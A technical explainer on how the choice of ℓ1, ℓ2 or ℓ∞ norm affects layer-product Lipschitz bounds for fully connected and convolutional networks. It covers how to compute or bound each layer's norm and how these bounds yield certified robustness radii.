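# Choosing the vector norm in layer-product Lipschitz bounds

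## The layer-product bound and where the norm enters

A neural network is a function that maps one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, to another, such as one score per class. Its Lipschitz constant limits how far the output can move relative to the input. If the constant is 5, an input change of length 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.5, whatever the starting input. Robustness researchers want this number because many trained networks give a different answer when an image changes too slightly for people to see. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) lists other uses, including guarantees about performance on new data and the stable training of image generators.

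Computing the Lipschitz constant of a network exactly is hard, so most people settle for an upper bound. The easiest to compute is the layer-product bound, which multiplies together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. These factors depend on the norm used to measure a vector's length, so the product can change a great deal with the choice of norm.

### Measuring vectors and functions

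Nearly all work on this subject uses the ℓp norms with p equal to 1, 2 or ∞. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. For example, the vector (3, −4) has ℓ1 norm 7, ℓ2 norm 5 and ℓ∞ norm 4.

Each norm limits input changes differently. An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε at once, while an ℓ1 limit caps the total change over all pixels and lets an attacker put all of it into one pixel. A guarantee's threat model is the set of changes it must cover.

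With a norm chosen, the Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

Some functions have no such L. Kim and colleagues give the exponential function as an example, since it becomes steeper without limit.

### One layer, then many

A fully connected layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. For two inputs x and y, the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, leaving W(x − y). The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the operator norm of W, which is the largest value of ‖Wa‖ / ‖a‖ over all nonzero vectors a. Gouk, Frank and colleagues derived it for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018). In ℓ2 it is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of W. In ℓ∞ it is the row-sum norm, the largest sum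 of absolute entries in a row, and in ℓ1 it is the column-sum norm, the largest such sum in a column. A convolutional layer is also a linear map plus a bias, so its Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of that map.

Between these linear steps, the network applies an activation function to each entry separately. The most common is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any two numbers s and t, ReLU(s) and ReLU(t) are no further apart than s and t. Applying ReLU to two vectors therefore never widens the gap between them in any coordinate, and an ℓp norm cannot grow unless the absolute value of some coordinate grows. So the Lipschitz constant of ReLU is at most 1 in every ℓp norm, and it is exactly 1 because ReLU leaves vectors with positive entries unchanged.

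The same argument works for any elementwise activation, with the steepest slope of the scalar function in place of 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) tabulates these slopes. The maximum slope is about 1.1 for Swish and 1.13 for GELU, so ten GELU layers multiply the bound by about 3.4. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so using 1 instead makes the bound 4 times larger for each sigmoid layer. These factors are the same in all three norms, so they do not affect the comparison.

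Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window of an image. Gouk and colleagues give it a constant of at most 1 in all ℓp norms, which holds when the windows do not overlap. If one entry is the maximum of k overlapping windows, it appears k times in the output, so a change to it grows by a factor of k in ℓ1 and √k in ℓ2. The constant is still 1 only in ℓ∞.

Joining the pieces takes one line. Let h be the first function and g the second. Then

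‖g(h(x)) − g(h(y))‖ ≤ L(g) ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L(g) L(h) ‖x − y‖.

So the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants. Repeating the step through a ReLU network with weight matrices W1, …, WK gives the layer-product bound:

L(f) ≤ ‖WK‖ · … · ‖W2‖ · ‖W1‖.

The norm enters in the middle of that line, where the distance between h(x) and h(y) is both an output distance for h and an input distance for g. The two inequalities can be combined only if both use the same norm for this distance. The usual choice is one norm throughout, but the proof also allows a mixed norm, with one norm for a layer's inputs and another for its outputs, as long as each layer's output norm is the next layer's input norm.

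The bound requires every layer to have a finite Lipschitz constant, which rules out transformers because they rely on dot-product self-attention. This layer computes its mixing weights from its input, and Kim and colleagues proved that it has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm when inputs can be arbitrarily large. The comparison of norms below therefore concerns fully connected and convolutional networks.

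### The constant as a steepest slope

For a network with a single output, the Lipschitz constant can also be written in terms of the gradient, which shows the role of the norm more clearly. Near a point x, a small input change δ changes the output by approximately the dot product of ∇f(x) and δ. The choice of norm determines which δ have norm 1, and therefore how large this dot product can be for such δ.

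- If the ℓ∞ norm limits δ, every entry can be +1 or −1. The best choice matches the signs of the gradient, and the sum is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.
- If the ℓ2 norm limits δ, the best choice points along the gradient, and the sum is the gradient's ℓ2 norm.
- If the ℓ1 norm limits δ, the best choice spends everything on the steepest coordinate, and the sum is the gradient's ℓ∞ norm.

For each input norm, the maximum rate of change at a point is the dual norm of the gradient, and the Lipschitz constant is the supremum of that dual norm over all inputs. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

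ReLU has a kink at zero, so a ReLU network has no gradient at some points. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extended the formula to functions with kinks, to several outputs and to any pair of input and output norms. With several outputs, the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, replaces the gradient, and its operator norm replaces the dual norm. At a kink, they use the Jacobians of nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of them. A weighted average cannot have a larger norm than every Jacobian in it, so a search for the maximum can skip the kinks, as *LipBaB* (2021) points out.

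Software can compute the wrong slope at points where ReLU is not differentiable. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whose slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at that point. They also proved that this kind of error can occur only for a set of weights of measure zero.

### Where the product overshoots

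The gradient formula makes it possible to see where the layer-product bound loses accuracy. At a given input each hidden ReLU neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. By the chain rule the Jacobian is

WK · DK−1 · … · W2 · D1 · W1,

where each D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros recording which neurons are on. The true constant is the largest norm of this product over the on/off patterns that some input produces. Suppose instead that every pattern counts, whether or not an input can produce it. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, call the resulting maximum the formal global Lipschitz constant.

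It lies between the other two quantities. Allowing more patterns can only raise the maximum, so the formal constant is at least the true one. And each D has operator norm at most 1, so splitting the matrix product into separate norms gives the layer-product bound as a ceiling. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, state the ordering for every operator norm that comes from a single ℓp norm:

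true constant ≤ formal constant ≤ layer-product bound.

The looseness ratio is the layer-product bound divided by the true constant in the same norm. A ratio of 1 means the bound is exact.

Some of the looseness does not depend on the norm. Take f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is just x written with two neurons. Its true constant is 1. The formal constant is 2, because it includes the case where both neurons are on, which never happens but would give a slope of 2. The layer-product bound is also 2 in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. In larger networks, the biases help determine which activation patterns can occur. Wang and colleagues note that the formal constant leaves out the biases, as does the product.

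The remaining gap, between the formal constant and the product, comes from treating layers separately. Each operator norm measures the most a layer can stretch any input, but the previous layer may not reach its own maximum stretch in the direction that the next layer stretches most. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) gives the condition for the product to be exact in ℓ2: the direction in which one layer's output is longest must, after the activation, line up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux expect that trained layers will not line up this way in practice.

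The smaller quantities, the exact and formal Lipschitz constants, are harder to compute than the layer product. Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the exact ℓ2 constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. Jordan and Dimakis showed, under a standard complexity assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation for ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The formal constant is a finite maximum, but checking every activation pattern of 100 hidden neurons means about 10^30 cases. For two-layer networks, Wang and colleagues give polynomial-time approximations to the formal constant, within a factor of 1.783 for ℓ∞ and about 1.25 for ℓ2. The layer product has no such accuracy guarantee, but it needs only one matrix norm per layer.

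### Two small networks

Two networks small enough to check by hand settle whether one norm always gives the tightest product.

**Example A.** The input has two entries, W1 = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], W2 = [1, 1], and ReLU sits between them. There are no biases, so

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

When both neurons are on, the gradient is (2, 0). When only one is on, it is (1, 1) or (1, −1), and when neither is on, it is zero. The largest ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms among these vectors are all 2, so the true constant is 2 for all three input norms.

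The layer-product bound is 2 × 2 = 4 in ℓ∞, because both rows of W1 and the single row of W2 have absolute sum 2. In ℓ2 it is 2, because both matrices have spectral norm √2. In ℓ1 it is also 2, because each column of W1 has absolute sum 2 and each column of W2 has absolute sum 1.

The ℓ∞ product is too large because W2 doubles only vectors whose two entries are equally large. To reach 4, the hidden vector would have to be (2, 2). An input of ℓ∞ norm 1 can make either hidden entry equal to 2, but not both: (1, 1) gives (2, 0), and (1, −1) gives (0, 2). The row-sum norm depends only on the largest entry a layer can output, so the product doesn't account for this limit on the two entries together.

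**Example B.** The input is a single number, W1 is a column of n ones, and W2 = [1, 0, …, 0]. The network copies its input to n neurons and outputs only the first, so f(x) = ReLU(x) and the true constant is 1. W2 has norm 1 in all three norms, so each product equals the norm of W1. The ℓ∞ product is the maximum row sum of W1, which is 1, so it is exact. The ℓ2 product is the spectral norm, √n, and the ℓ1 product is the column sum, n. With 100 neurons, the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 products are 1, 10 and 100.

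| | True constant | ℓ∞ product | ℓ2 product | ℓ1 product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Example B | 1 | 1 | √n | n |

Here the ℓ1 and ℓ2 products reflect all n copies, although the second layer discards all but one. None of the three norms gives the tightest product on every network, since Example A rules out ℓ∞ and Example B rules out ℓ1 and ℓ2 for any n above 1.

The raw products are comparable in both examples because the true constant is the same in all three norms, but in general it depends on the norm. For example, the function that adds up d inputs has true constant d in ℓ∞, √d in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ1. This function is a single linear layer, so the bound is exact in each norm. A smaller product in one norm may therefore only mean that the norms measure different things, so a fair comparison of tightness uses the looseness ratio.

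### How ℓ2 became the default

The bound first appeared in its ℓ2 form. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make a classifier fail, and they looked for an explanation in how much each layer can amplify a change. They measured changes by Euclidean length and multiplied the layers' spectral norms to bound how much the whole network can amplify them. Scaman and Virmaux credit them with the first upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant.

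Szegedy and colleagues computed the layer bounds for AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The eight bounds range from 2.75 to 11, but their product is about 793,000, before counting the network's normalisation layers. A bound that large allows an input change of length 0.001 to move the output by up to about 793. Szegedy and colleagues note that a small bound guarantees that no harmful perturbations exist, but a large one does not prove that they do.

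They also suggested penalising the layer bounds during training, and later work did this mostly in ℓ2. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added a penalty on large spectral norms. Miyato and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, rescaled each weight matrix to have spectral norm 1. Gouk and colleagues (2018), who worked with ℓ1 and ℓ∞, wrote that earlier work had considered only ℓ2. That was mostly true in practice, although Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, had already stated the layer constants for a general ℓp norm.

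Recent papers still tend to default to ℓ2. Luo and colleagues use the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant unless they specify otherwise, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, simply gives the spectral norm as the constant of a linear layer. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) derives the product for an arbitrary ℓp norm and then adopts ℓ2 in a single sentence. Pintore and Després, among others, object that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are sometimes the better choice. The derivation gives no reason to prefer ℓ2, so any case for it has to rest on how much computation the norm takes, the threat model or how loose the bound is in real networks.

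## Computing the three norms for dense and convolutional layers

The ℓ2 (spectral) norm is the hardest of the three to compute. Adding up absolute weights gives the row-sum and column-sum norms exactly. The spectral norm requires an iterative method, and the usual one approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early can give a Lipschitz bound that is too small to be valid.

### Row sums and column sums

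Let wij be the entry of W in row i and column j. If every entry of an input a has absolute value at most 1, then entry i of Wa satisfies

|wi1 a1 + … + win an| ≤ |wi1| + … + |win|.

If the entries of a lie between −1 and 1, no entry of Wa can exceed the largest absolute row sum of W in magnitude, so the ℓ∞ operator norm is at most that sum. Setting each aj to the sign of wij, where i is the row with the largest sum, attains this bound. No term in that row is then negative, so the output entry equals the row sum.

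For ℓ1, think of Wa as a combination of the columns of W, with a1, …, an as coefficients. The triangle inequality gives

‖Wa‖1 ≤ |a1| · ‖column 1‖1 + … + |an| · ‖column n‖1.

When the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1, the right-hand side is a weighted average of the column sums, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. An input with a 1 in the coordinate for the column with the largest sum and zeros elsewhere reaches this bound, because Wa is then that column.

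For example, let W = [[2, −1, 3], [0, 4, 1]]. The absolute row sums are 6 and 5, so the row-sum norm is 6. The sign vector (1, −1, 1) attains it, since W maps that vector to (6, −3), whose ℓ∞ norm is 6. The absolute column sums are 2, 5 and 4, so the column-sum norm is 5. The input (0, 1, 0) attains this norm because its output, (−1, 4), has ℓ1 norm 5.

Transposing a matrix swaps its rows and columns, so the row-sum norm of W is the column-sum norm of Wᵀ. More generally, the ℓp operator norm of a matrix equals the ℓq operator norm of its transpose whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, a rule that *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞* (Hendrickx and Olshevsky, 2009) relies on. The spectral norm is the case p = q = 2, so it is the same for W and Wᵀ.

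Either sum takes one pass over the weights, so the cost grows in proportion to their number, as Gouk and colleagues note.

### Power iteration and its error

The standard way to estimate a spectral norm is power iteration:

1. Choose a random vector x.
2. Multiply x by W, then multiply the result by Wᵀ.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then report ‖Wx‖2 / ‖x‖2.

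The right singular vectors v1, v2, … of W are perpendicular directions, which W stretches by the singular values σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ …. The method works because each round multiplies the component of x along vi by σi², so the ratio of the v2 component to the v1 component is multiplied by (σ2/σ1)². Ten rounds shrink this ratio by a factor of about a million if σ2 is half of σ1, but by only 18% if σ2 is 99% of σ1.

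The spectral norm of W is the maximum of ‖Wx‖2 / ‖x‖2 over nonzero x. Power iteration computes this ratio for a particular x, so it gives an underestimate until it has fully converged. A product of underestimates may be smaller than the network's true Lipschitz constant, and a certificate based on it may cover perturbations that change the prediction.

The 2 × 3 matrix above has singular values of about 4.16 and 3.70. When the iteration starts from (1, 0, 0), the ratio is 3.75 after one round, 3.78 after two and 3.81 after three. Someone waiting for the estimate to settle could easily stop there, 8% below the larger singular value. Progress is slow because the starting vector's component along v2 is nearly four times its component along v1. After ten rounds the ratio is 4.11.

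*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy et al., 2023) measured this error on 100 random matrices of size 2000 × 1000. The estimate was too low by 3.3% on average after 10 rounds and by 0.14% after 100, and some runs needed up to 5,000 rounds to converge fully. An underestimate of 3.3% in each of 20 layers would make the product about half its correct value.

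### Certified upper bounds on the spectral norm

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is also the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so it is never below the largest one. It is usually too large because the other singular values add to it. Delattre and colleagues reduce their contribution with a method they call Gram iteration. They replace W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value, and then repeat the step on the result. Taking the Frobenius norm at any stage and undoing the powers gives the bound

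σ1 ≤ (σ1^m + σ2^m + …)^(1/m),

where m starts at 2 and doubles with each replacement. As m grows, σ1 dominates the sum.

For the 2 × 3 matrix, the successive bounds are 5.57, 4.70, 4.34, 4.20 and 4.16. Each is valid, so stopping early only makes the bound looser. On the random matrices, the bound after ten steps was at most 0.0007% above the true value. The ten steps took 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 10 milliseconds for 100 rounds of power iteration and 1.5 seconds for a full singular value decomposition. The entries grow so fast that the program has to rescale the matrix at every step, and the bound is valid only if the program undoes this scaling at the end. Gram iteration also requires the matrix itself, whereas power iteration requires only a way to multiply vectors by it.

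In a follow-up, Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, proved that the Frobenius norm can give way to any matrix norm for which ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖. The row-sum norm is one of these, and it leads to a bound that needs no iteration. Since WᵀW stretches v1 by σ1², its row-sum norm is at least σ1². Splitting the product then gives

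σ1² ≤ ‖WᵀW‖∞ ≤ ‖Wᵀ‖∞ ‖W‖∞ = ‖W‖1 ‖W‖∞,

and therefore

‖W‖2 ≤ √(‖W‖1 ‖W‖∞).

For the 2 × 3 matrix, this bound is √30, or about 5.48, compared with a true value of 4.16. Stopping one step earlier, at √‖WᵀW‖∞, gives 4.47 but requires computing WᵀW.

The bound is loose mainly because the row and column sums use absolute values, which discard the signs of the entries. Pintore and Després give the example [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], whose spectral norm is √2. Changing the −1 to 1 raises the spectral norm to 2. The row and column sums are 2 for both matrices, so the bound is also 2, which is exact for the all-positive matrix and 41% too high for the original. The gap can grow with size. An n × n matrix of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows has spectral norm √n, while the bound is n.

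Multiplying the inequality over all layers shows that the ℓ2 product is never larger than the geometric mean of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ products. In Example B above, the two are equal, since √n is the geometric mean of 1 and n. This compares only the raw products, so it does not determine which norm has the smallest looseness ratio.

### Row and column sums of a convolution

A convolutional layer has a small filter Fij for each pair of an output channel i and an input channel j. To compute one pixel of output channel i, the layer multiplies a window of each input channel by the matching filter, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The layer's matrix W has one row per output pixel and one column per input pixel. With 64 input channels, 64 output channels, 3 × 3 filters and a 32 × 32 image, W has about 4.3 billion entries, but the filters contain only 36,864 weights.

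Gouk and colleagues found the row and column sums without building W. Suppose that the filter moves one pixel at a time (stride 1) and that a window running off one edge continues from the opposite edge (circular padding). The row for a pixel in output channel i then contains every entry of Fi1, Fi2, … exactly once, and zeros elsewhere. Now follow one pixel of input channel j as the window slides over it. It meets each filter entry once for every output channel, so its column contains every entry of F1j, F2j, … exactly once. Writing |Fij| for the sum of the absolute entries of a filter, this gives

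‖W‖∞ = the maximum over output channels i of |Fi1| + |Fi2| + …

‖W‖1 = the maximum over input channels j of |F1j| + |F2j| + …

A one-dimensional layer with two input channels, two output channels and filters of width 3 is small enough to work through:

| | From input channel 1 | From input channel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To output channel 1 | (1, −2, 1), sum 4 | (0, 1, 0), sum 1 | 5 |
| To output channel 2 | (1, 1, 1), sum 3 | (0, −1, 0), sum 1 | 4 |
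| Total | 7 | 2 | |

The ℓ∞ norm is the larger row total, 5, and the ℓ1 norm is the larger column total, 7. Neither norm depends on the image size.

Most networks use zero padding instead, which treats everything outside the image as zero. Rows and columns for pixels near the edge are then missing some filter entries, but those in the middle are complete. If the padding keeps the image size unchanged and the image is at least as wide as the filter, both formulas remain exact. On smaller images they are still valid upper bounds but can be too large. For example, on a signal of two pixels, the filter (1, −2, 1) becomes the matrix [[−2, 1], [1, −2]], whose absolute row and column sums are 3, while the formulas give 4.

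A stride of 2 computes only every second output, which deletes rows from W. The remaining rows are still complete away from the edges, so the ℓ∞ formula stays exact. The columns lose entries, because each input pixel is now multiplied by only some of the filter entries. In the example, a pixel of input channel 1 is multiplied by either the outer entries of its two filters, with absolute sum 4, or the middle entries, with absolute sum 3. The true ℓ1 norm is 4, but the formula still gives 7. For images with a stride of s in both directions, the ℓ1 formula can be too large by a factor of up to s². To get the exact norm, group the filter entries by the pixels they multiply and take the largest absolute sum of any group.

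### The spectral norm of a convolution

Power iteration can also run without building the matrix. Gouk and colleagues replace multiplication by W with a forward pass through the convolution, and multiplication by Wᵀ with the backward pass that training software already provides. This accounts for padding and stride automatically, but the result is still an underestimate, and each iteration takes longer on larger images.

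Yoshida and Miyato, and later Miyato and colleagues, used a shortcut. They reshaped the filters into a matrix with one row per output channel and took its largest singular value. For the example layer this matrix is

[[1, −2, 1, 0, 1, 0], [1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 0]],

and its spectral norm is 2.70. The layer's own spectral norm is 4.19, with circular padding and an even number of pixels.

The shortcut fails because the reshaped matrix describes only one window, while the windows of a real layer overlap and one input can produce a large output in all of them. For example, within one window, the filter (1, −2, 1) maps an input of Euclidean norm 1 to an output of at most √6, about 2.45. But a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 produces 4 or −4 at every position, so the layer multiplies its norm by 4.

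Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024) point out in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* that the reshaped kernel is a submatrix of W, so the kernel's norm cannot exceed the layer's. Their main theorem also implies that, at stride 1, the layer's norm is at most √(hw) times the kernel's for filters of height h and width w. A 3 × 3 filter whose entries are all 1 reaches this limit of 3, because its reshaped kernel has norm 3 and, with circular padding, the layer multiplies a constant image by 9. A network whose reshaped kernels all have norm 1 may therefore have layers with a spectral norm of 3.

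Certified bounds for convolutions use the same structure. With circular padding, a Fourier transform splits W for an n × n image into n² separate matrices, each with just one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices, and Delattre and colleagues' 2023 method runs Gram iteration on all of them in parallel. Their 2024 follow-up gives two methods for zero padding. One multiplies the circular result by a correction factor slightly above 1. The other repeatedly convolves the kernel with itself, which takes the place of forming WᵀW, and then sums absolute filter entries much as in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ formulas.

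The bound by Grishina and colleagues does not depend on the image size, and it covers both kinds of padding as well as strides larger than 1. They multiply the kernel by four unit vectors, one each for the output channels, input channels, filter rows and filter columns, and look for the largest value this can produce. At stride 1, that value times √(hw) is an upper bound on the layer's spectral norm. The bound was between 1% and 13% too high on random kernels. On the image classifier ResNet18, it was 82% too high for the first layer and at most 43% too high for the rest. They search for the maximum with a method related to power iteration, which can stop below the maximum, and then the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. They recommend several restarts if there is no good starting point.

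Stride also affects the spectral norm. For ResNet18's first layer, which has a stride of 2, Grishina and colleagues report an exact spectral norm of 8.2. Delattre and colleagues list 15.91 for the same filters, which is the value for stride 1. That is still a valid upper bound, since moving from stride 1 to stride 2 only removes rows from the layer's matrix, which cannot increase the norm, but it is nearly twice the exact value.

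Such errors compound over a network. The 2023 experiments used whole-network bounds from 100 rounds of power iteration as the reference. Gram iteration gave a bound 1.47 times the reference for ResNet18 and 1.92 times for the much deeper ResNet152. An older bound by Singla and Feizi is √(hw) times the smallest norm among four reshapings of the kernel. It gave network bounds 88 times the reference for ResNet18 and about 84,000 times for ResNet152.

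### Pooling and batch normalisation

Max pooling with overlapping windows adds a factor to the ℓ1 and ℓ2 products. With 3 × 3 windows and a stride of 2, a pixel lies in up to four windows, so the factors are 4 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ2. Average pooling is linear, so its factor is an ordinary operator norm. Averaging non-overlapping 2 × 2 blocks has norm 1/4 in ℓ1, 1/2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞.

Batch normalisation rescales and shifts each channel. Gouk, Pfahringer and colleagues (2018), in *MaxGain*, write the rescaling as a diagonal matrix whose entries are learned scales divided by the standard deviations of the activations. The operator norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest absolute entry under all three vector norms. During training the standard deviations depend on the other examples in the batch, so the bound applies to the trained network, where they are fixed. Delattre and colleagues remark that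 published network constants rarely include this factor, although a small standard deviation can make it large.

Merging batch normalisation's scales into the preceding convolution often gives a tighter bound than multiplying the two norms. If the scales for the example layer's output channels are 1 and 2, multiplying the separate ℓ∞ norms gives 5 × 2 = 10. Scaling the filters first gives channel totals of 5 and 8, so the merged norm is 8.

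### Other values of p

Researchers concentrate on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ partly because no efficient exact method is known for other ℓp norms. Hendrickx and Olshevsky proved that for any other rational p, no algorithm can approximate the operator norm to arbitrary relative precision in polynomial time unless P = NP. This holds even if every entry of the matrix is −1, 0 or 1.

Their proof starts with p above 2. They construct a matrix that stretches all 2^n vectors of +1s and −1s equally, and every other direction less. They then add rows that encode a graph, with so little weight that the input stretched most stays very close to one of these sign vectors. Finding the best sign vector amounts to dividing the graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, which is NP-hard. The transpose rule extends the result to p between 1 and 2.

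In *Approximating Matrix p-norms*, Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan (2010) showed that even an approximation within a fixed constant factor is NP-hard. But they also showed that for matrices without negative entries, a method similar to power iteration converges in polynomial time. *Estimating the matrix p → q norm* (2023) lists related hardness results for mixed norms.

A layer-product bound does not need the exact norm of each layer, so other values of p remain usable. A standard interpolation inequality gives

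‖W‖p ≤ ‖W‖1^(1/p) · ‖W‖∞^(1 − 1/p),

which needs only the row and column sums. At p = 2 it is the square-root bound derived above.

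## Matching the norm to the perturbations a certificate must cover

A norm that is easy to compute is of little use if it doesn't measure the perturbations the certificate must cover. The norm on the network's input determines which perturbations are covered, and the norm on its output affects the size of the certified radius.

### From margin to radius

A classifier gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Let c be the predicted class for an input x. The margin m(x) is the score of c minus the highest score of any other class. A perturbation can change the prediction only if the score of some other class j reaches that of c, which requires the gap between the two scores to shrink by at least m(x).

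Suppose the perturbation has norm at most ε and the network has Lipschitz bound L, with the ℓr norm measuring distances between score vectors. The scores then change by a vector v with ‖v‖r ≤ Lε. How far the gap can shrink depends on r:

- In ℓ1, all scores share one budget. Raising the score of j by t leaves Lε − t for lowering the score of c, so the gap shrinks by at most Lε.
- In ℓ2, the most damaging v moves each of the two scores by Lε/√2, and the gap shrinks by √2 · Lε.
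- In ℓ∞, both scores can move by the full Lε, and the gap shrinks by 2Lε.

The general factor is 2^(1−1/r), which follows from Hölder's inequality. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

ε < m(x) / (2^(1−1/r) · L).

Luo and colleagues prove this with the same norm on inputs and outputs, but the argument also works when the two differ. The ℓ2 version goes back to Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama's *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). With a margin of 3 and L = 10, the certified radius is 0.3 for an ℓ1 output norm, 0.21 for ℓ2 and 0.15 for ℓ∞.

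L also depends on the output norm, so this doesn't make ℓ1 the best output norm. If all ten of a classifier's scores rise by 1, the output moves by 10 in ℓ1, about 3.2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞, although the prediction doesn't change.

Neither the margin nor the Lipschitz constant measures robustness on its own. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 multiplies both by 10 and leaves the certified radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues give an example using one image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The margin of a standard ResNet-56 classifier fell from 10.2 to 0 within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, while a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

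Once L is known, computing the radius takes a single run of the network. Power iteration can underestimate L, which makes the radius too large, and bugs in the certifying program can cause similar errors. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in the published code of GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at a radius of 1.58, even though many adversarial examples lay within that distance.

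Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate can be valid even when the predicted class is wrong, because the radius only bounds the distance to the nearest change of class. If an attacker has already altered the image, the certificate may protect the attacker's label. Their extreme example is a classifier that gives every input the same class with the same confidence, so that every point is certified but the classifier is useless.

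### Bounding one pair of classes at a time

The factor 2^(1−1/r) allows for the worst possible movement of two scores, but the last layer's weights limit how those scores can move. Let h(x) be the output of the last hidden layer, and let wc and wj be the rows of the final weight matrix for classes c and j. The gap between the two scores is

(wc − wj) · h(x) + bc − bj.

This is a network with a single output, whose last weight matrix is the row wc − wj. If Lh is a Lipschitz bound for h in the ℓp norm, the prediction cannot change as long as

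ε < (score of c − score of j) / (‖wc − wj‖q · Lh) for every other class j,

where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The difference of rows thus needs its ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ certificate, its ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 certificate and its largest absolute entry for an ℓ1 certificate. Tsuzuku and colleagues give the ℓ2 case and used it in their experiments. Checking only the runner-up is not enough, because a class further behind may have a row that differs more from wc.

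The final matrix [[2, 1], [2, −1]], for example, has row-sum norm 3, spectral norm √8 and column-sum norm 4. Multiplying these by the output factors 2, √2 and 1 gives 6, 4 and 4. Replacing these products with the norm of the row difference (0, 2), which is 2 in all three cases, makes the certified radius three times as large in ℓ∞ and twice as large in ℓ2 and ℓ1. The radius grows because both rows have a 2 in the first position, so a change in the first hidden neuron moves both scores equally and cannot affect which is higher.

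The pairwise bound is never worse than the general one. The difference wc − wj is Wᵀ applied to a vector with one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has ℓq norm 2^(1/q) = 2^(1−1/p), and the ℓq norm of Wᵀ equals the ℓp norm of W. The two bounds coincide if the network has two classes whose rows are exact opposites.

In *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020) extended the pairwise idea to the whole network. For an MNIST classifier with one hidden layer, they bounded the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of each score difference, treating both layers jointly. They computed these constants once, over a region containing every image and its allowed perturbations, and reused them for all 10,000 test images.

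Pairwise bounds do not compensate for a loose bound on the earlier layers. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) also bounds each score difference directly, instead of using √2 times the whole network's constant or the sum of two classes' constants. Even so, a naive Lipschitz estimate certified barely 1% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, while the paper's tighter estimate certified a significant share.

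### What each ball contains

Balls of the same radius in the three norms agree about changes to a single input value, which can be as large as ε in each. They differ in how much the other values can change at the same time. The table gives the largest change per value when several values change equally:

| Values that change | ℓ∞ ball | ℓ2 ball | ℓ1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε | ε | ε |
| 100 | ε | ε/10 | ε/100 |
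| All d | ε | ε/√d | ε/d |

Faint noise over the whole image fits the ℓ∞ ball, and several faulty pixels fit an ℓ1 ball with a fairly large radius. The ℓ2 ball limits the sum of the squared pixel changes without restricting how they are distributed across the image.

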